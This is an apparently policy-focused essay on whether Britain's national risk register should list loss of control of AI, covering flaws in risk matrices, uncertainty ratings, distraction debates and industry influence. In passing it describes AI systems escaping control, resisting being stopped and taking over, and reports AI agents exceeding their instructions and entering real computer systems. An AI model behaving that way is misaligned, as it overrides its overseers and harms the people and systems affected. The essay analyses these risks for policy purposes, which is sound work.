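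This is a good reason to distrust a low estimate of catastrophe that depends on AI improving slowly. It also slightly weakens the case for preferring superforecasters to AI experts. But it doesn't validate the high estimates. An olympiad has a fixed date and a published result, so people soon find out who was right. Someone can be right about the pace of progress and still be badly wrong about whether an AI system will escape control, resist attempts to stop it and do enormous damage, all of which a catastrophe requires. Better AI could also help defenders.

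### What the matrix does with extreme risks

Even with a perfect estimate, the matrix would give an accident that killed 1,500 people and the extinction of humanity the same impact score of 5, because its top band is open-ended. Hilton calculated that if the scale continued in the same pattern, COVID-19 would score 7 or 8 and the death of everyone in Britain would score 11.

The cap makes some sense for emergency planners. A disaster that kills several thousand people already calls for a full national response, so knowing that another danger is a thousand times worse might change their plans little. The cap makes much less sense for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

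In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined the mathematics of risk matrices in general. He found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly fewer than one in ten. It could also rate the smaller of two risks higher. The results were worst when the more severe hazards were also less frequent. In those cases, using a matrix could lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

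Two invented hazards show how this could happen on the UK scales. One has a 30% chance of killing 250 people, so it scores 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The other has a 0.5% chance of killing 500,000 people, so it scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Someone looking for the dots nearest the top right-hand corner would choose the first. But multiplying probability by deaths gives 75 expected deaths for the first and 2,500 for the second. An extreme AI scenario would probably resemble the second.

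Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson showed a similar problem with national risk assessments in a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. Their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum (Boyd and Wilson 2023) describes six hypothetical risks. Three ended up close together near the high-priority corner of the matrix, although one of those three had 20 times the expected deaths of another. They also varied the scenario, the period (one year or 50), the discount on future lives and the decision rule, and the order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses.

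These are serious criticisms of the method, but the critics still want extreme risks included. Boyd and Wilson call the exclusion of global catastrophes from national assessments a "critical process error". They argue that several of these dangers have higher expected deaths than the usual entries, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. Hilton also wants low-probability and emerging risks included. Anyone who cites this work to oppose an AI entry has to explain why a faulty matrix is a reason to omit AI rather than to change the matrix.

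Boyd and Wilson propose replacing the matrix with a ranking by expected harm, using an agreed scenario, period and discount rate. For a scenario that killed everyone in Britain, a 0.1% chance would mean about 69,000 expected deaths, while a 10% chance would mean 6.9 million. Both figures would probably put AI near the top of the list, but its estimated importance would differ a hundredfold depending on which probability was used. The matrix obscures the scale of an extreme risk, but it also limits how much damage one bad estimate can do. Critics who distrust the probabilities should therefore be wary of replacing it with expected harm.

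In 2019 the Cabinet Office told readers to concentrate on the planning that came out of the assessment rather than on where a risk appeared in the matrix. The UK government is less cautious in its 2026 guide. It says the consistent scales let organisations compare threats "accurately" and prioritise their actions, a claim that would be hard to defend for an AI entry.

### Changing the method

Supporters of an entry can answer many of these objections by showing the uncertainty more clearly. The register already has uncertainty bars and confidence ratings, and planners who saw a bar across four likelihood columns would know not to rely on the dot. Hilton suggested giving a numerical probability with a score for the quality of the evidence. Neither approach would fix the impact scale, which stops at 5, so officials would also need to add higher bands.

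In *Confidence in risk assessments* (2019), the statistician Jonathan Rougier proposed a more precise measure of confidence for national risk assessments, developed after an internship with the Cabinet Office's risk team. Experts would imagine repeating the assessment in, say, five years and give the range in which they are 90% sure their new probability would fall. Iceland had 12 large explosive eruptions between 1730 and 2018, which gives a chance of 4.2% a year. Rougier was 90% sure that the figure would still be between 3.8% and 5.0% in 30 years. With only one year of records, the same method gives a five-year range of roughly 10% to 80%.

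AI is much closer to the one-year case. Rougier's calculation also assumes that no surprise will change the expert's basic understanding of how the events arise, which is hard to believe about AI. A range that reflected this uncertainty would be very wide, but it would still be useful because it would show whether a low score is based on centuries of data or on a guess.

Some hazards already in national risk registers also have uncertain likelihoods. Boyd and Wilson report that Switzerland put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in its 2015 assessment and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Switzerland included solar storms without having a settled probability for them.

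A longer window would better account for growing dangers but make the estimate more speculative. The House of Lords committee's proposed 15-year assessment is a reasonable compromise, because officials could keep the five-year score for emergency planning and use the longer assessment for prevention.

Another option is to assess AI catastrophes separately from the matrix. The committee recommended grouping risks by the kind of management they need, using categories devised by the risk scholar Ortwin Renn. One of these, "Pandora's box", is for dangers whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be widespread, persistent and irreversible. Extreme loss of control fits that description well. A separate assessment could still name an owner and list the capabilities needed, as a register entry does. The main drawback is that people who use the matrix to set priorities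 might overlook the separate assessment.

Excluding loss of control of AI from a risk register because it is too unlikely requires a speculative estimate, just as including it does, and that estimate usually goes unpublished. Hilton pointed out that the national assessment excluded scenarios less likely than once in 100,000 years, which forced officials to drop poorly understood risks on the basis of "extremely speculative estimates".

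Officials need some way to reject far-fetched dangers, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an alien invasion, which governments sensibly ignore. They can ask whether there is evidence for any of the steps that would lead to the disaster, without first agreeing on a probability. There is no such evidence for an alien invasion. AI agents, however, have already exceeded their instructions and entered real computer systems, which is evidence for at least the early steps towards loss of control.

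## Whether an AI catastrophe entry would distract from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates unlikely disasters, treats the editorial as typical of the criticism that existential risk gets too much attention.

The distraction objection combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who hear about AI catastrophes worry less about biased decisions, fraud and fake images. The second is that preparing for catastrophes takes money, staff and ministers' time away from dealing with those harms. The third is that talk of catastrophe lets AI companies decide which risks count.

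Each claim predicts a different result if the UK added loss of control to its register. If the claim about public concern is right, surveys after publication would show people worrying less about present harms. If the claim about resources is right, departments would move officials and funding from bias and fraud to loss of control. If companies decide which risks count, they would supply most of the scenario and evidence, and the entry would focus on future systems rather than the products they already sell. The critics who make these claims were writing about AI policy in general, so these predictions extend their arguments to registers.

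### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

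The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans, ratings of immediate harms rose very slightly on all three measures, but the increases could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

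One result suggests that existential warnings may distract from present harms. In the second experiment, with 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The largest experiment did not find this drop, but it had no British participants. The evidence against distraction is therefore slightly weaker for a British register than the paper's title suggests.

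Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not kept the public engaged, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

A few headlines in a survey can't reproduce months of news coverage, but a register entry would probably get much less coverage than that. The claim about public concern is the weakest of the three.

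### Money and ministers' time

Participants in these experiments could rate every danger highly, but governments can't fund everything. The claim about resources is therefore more serious, and the experiments didn't test it.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, after prominent AI experts called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They pointed out that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that academics can study only so many problems, that funders have to choose between them, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. The paper compared AI with asteroids. A large impact could wipe out humanity, but countries spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and more pressing problems, such as climate change, need the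 money.

This is a good argument against making extinction a global priority, but a register entry is a much smaller commitment. Richards and colleagues also supported some research on extinction from AI. They expected people to have warning, because AI would depend on humans until machines could run the mines, chip factories and power stations by themselves. They called steps towards that independence "checkpoints". Somebody in government would have to watch for these checkpoints, and the owner of a register entry could do that.

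*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, recommended that policymakers and researchers spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent harms, especially as resources were shrinking. It also argued that progress had slowed and that there was still plenty of time to deal with superintelligence. That part of the argument is now out of date. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above the trend. Ministers' time is still limited, but waiting is now much harder to justify.

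British policy in 2023 provides some evidence on budgets. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes how the government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce to build up British AI, then turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) by November. During that period, the government disbanded two advisory bodies with broader remits. The institute had a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade, including £100 million for its first two financial years. A government competition to reduce AI bias was worth £400,000.

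Those figures are incomplete. The committee also noted other programmes, including an extra £54 million for research on secure and trustworthy AI, and regulators were already dealing with discrimination and privacy. The institute's money did not come from a fund for reducing bias. The taskforce was originally meant to encourage the use of AI, so the clearest shift was from promoting AI to testing it. That supports the view that safety can displace other goals, but it doesn't show that safety displaced work on present harms.

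Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the government's work remained balanced despite the change in rhetoric, while the computer scientist Wendy Hall thought it had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The committee largely agreed with Hall. It wanted more support for innovation and a more deliberate focus on near-term risks such as cyber crime, child abuse images, disinformation and discrimination. It called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers.

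Opponents of an AI entry could quote that conclusion, but the committee distinguished extinction from catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage, which matches the top impact band in the national register. It considered this unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and it wanted the institute to publish warning indicators "as an immediate priority". Although the committee wanted less attention to extinction, it also asked the government to publish an AI risk register, ideally aligned with the NSRA, that included societal risks.

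### What the government has done since

In May 2024, the technology secretary assured the committee that the government's strategy was balanced (Donelan, 2024). The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, had just called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and accused it of avoiding a contentious choice, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Reluctance to take sides between AI companies and the creative industries would explain that failure, even if worry about catastrophe had distracted no one.

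After the change of government, Vallance became a science minister and replied to a Lords debate on the report. In the speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Vallance called the existential threat "hotly debated" and described a central team of policymakers and experts who monitor and prepare for AI risks. Vallance also listed measures on present harms, including a treaty on AI and human rights, powers to protect children online and a standard for disclosing how departments use algorithms.

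The measures that the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 also cover both loss of control of AI and ordinary cyber security. In two pilots, the government had already used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own systems. Fixing them helps protect against criminals today and would also make it harder for an AI agent to spread. Work on bias or fraud is less likely to help with loss of control in this way. The announcements also don't show how officials divide their time, so some attention may still be diverted from present harms.

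### Who decides which risks count

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the argument about industry influence in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focusing mainly on American defence. They discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and that society's representatives should decide how much of it people ought to tolerate. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

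No public body has agreed on comparable limits for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety groups have supplied their own. A developer can promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how many deaths that means or what probability it would accept. Khlaaf and Myers West also think that speculation about extinction and an arms race with China helps companies justify weaker standards for military AI, where an ordinary malfunction could kill people.

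The Lords committee heard related warnings about regulatory capture, in which rules end up favouring the companies they are supposed to control. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz feared that large AI companies could use speculative risks to create a "government-protected cartel". But there are commercial interests on both sides. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, a Google vice president co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with three others, and Meta donates to Brookings, which says its donors don't influence its findings. Officials can't settle whether loss of control is dangerous by asking which companies would benefit.

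A register entry would solve part of the problem that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. A government department would own it, outside experts would challenge it, and "catastrophic" would have a published definition in terms of deaths and costs in pounds. But it would not answer Starr's question of how much risk is acceptable, because an impact score only measures harm.

Companies could still influence the entry through the evidence they provide. In 2024 Vallance said the institute tested leading companies' models under voluntary arrangements. The public knows about several of the 2026 incidents because the companies reported them. A department without its own specialists might accept a company's account of what its systems can do. The Lords committee recommended safeguards for AI policy, including staff who deliberately challenge proposals, better technical training for officials and more openness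 about conflicts of interest. These would be well worth applying to an AI entry, especially if the government publishes the names of the experts it consulted.

### What leaving it out would achieve

Biased decisions, most AI-enabled fraud and abusive synthetic images are chronic risks, so leaving loss of control off a register of sudden emergencies would not get them added. The Lords committee cited the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran local branches, as a warning about relying on bad technology. That disaster unfolded over many years, so a list of sudden emergencies would probably have missed it, whether or not the list had an AI entry.

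Adding an entry doesn't require removing another either. In 2026 the government added seven entries and removed only one. The Cabinet Office said it removed that entry, on disruption to Russian gas supplies, because Britain now relies less on Russian gas.

Present harms can be listed in the register when they might cause a distinct emergency. In 2024 the Lords committee outlined reasonable worst-case scenarios for language models, including more infectious cyber attacks on public services and interference that led to a prolonged dispute over an election result. The register now has entries for both kinds of danger, although there is no evidence that the committee's work led to them. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber entries to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

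Critics who want the register to do more about present harms could propose scenarios of their own, which would help far more than excluding loss of control. For example, a faulty AI system might wrongly stop benefit payments to half a million people in one week. Councils and charities would have to find emergency food and cash for them, which is the kind of work emergency planners do.

### What an entry would cost

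A better argument for the critics is that a new entry creates work. The science department would be the obvious owner, but its AI specialists also work on present harms. In 2024 the Lords committee found that the government was too slow to staff the central teams meant to help regulators with AI. Moving even a few specialists to the new entry could therefore delay work on present harms.

Local planners would also have work to do. If each of England's 38 local resilience forums spent ten working days on the entry, the total would be 380 days, or more than a year and a half of one person's working time. That is a small amount of time for a useful plan, but most of it would be wasted if the entry contained nothing hospitals and councils could act on.

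Some of the national work will happen anyway, since the science department's own risk register already covers loss of control. An entry would mainly add scoring, outside scrutiny and local planning. The government could reduce the burden by waiting to involve local forums until it had specific advice for them, but this would delay local planning, one of the main benefits of an entry.

A weak entry could also damage trust in the rest of the register. Planners use the register because they believe its scores for different risks, such as floods and power cuts, rest on similar standards. If they decided the AI score was a guess, they might start to doubt the others. The Cabinet Office is also planning a national campaign to persuade households to prepare for floods, severe weather and cyber attacks, and public ridicule of the register could make that harder. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought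 existential risks from AI were less likely than immediate harms, so many people might find an entry about AI taking over the country far-fetched.

This worry is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Leaving out a danger can also damage trust, as the criticism of pandemic planning after COVID-19 showed. Officials could defend an entry about AI agents disrupting hospitals by pointing to incidents ministers have already described to Parliament, and they could give it a low confidence rating. But they would find it much harder to defend a precise score for a permanent AI takeover, and critics would be right to object to one.
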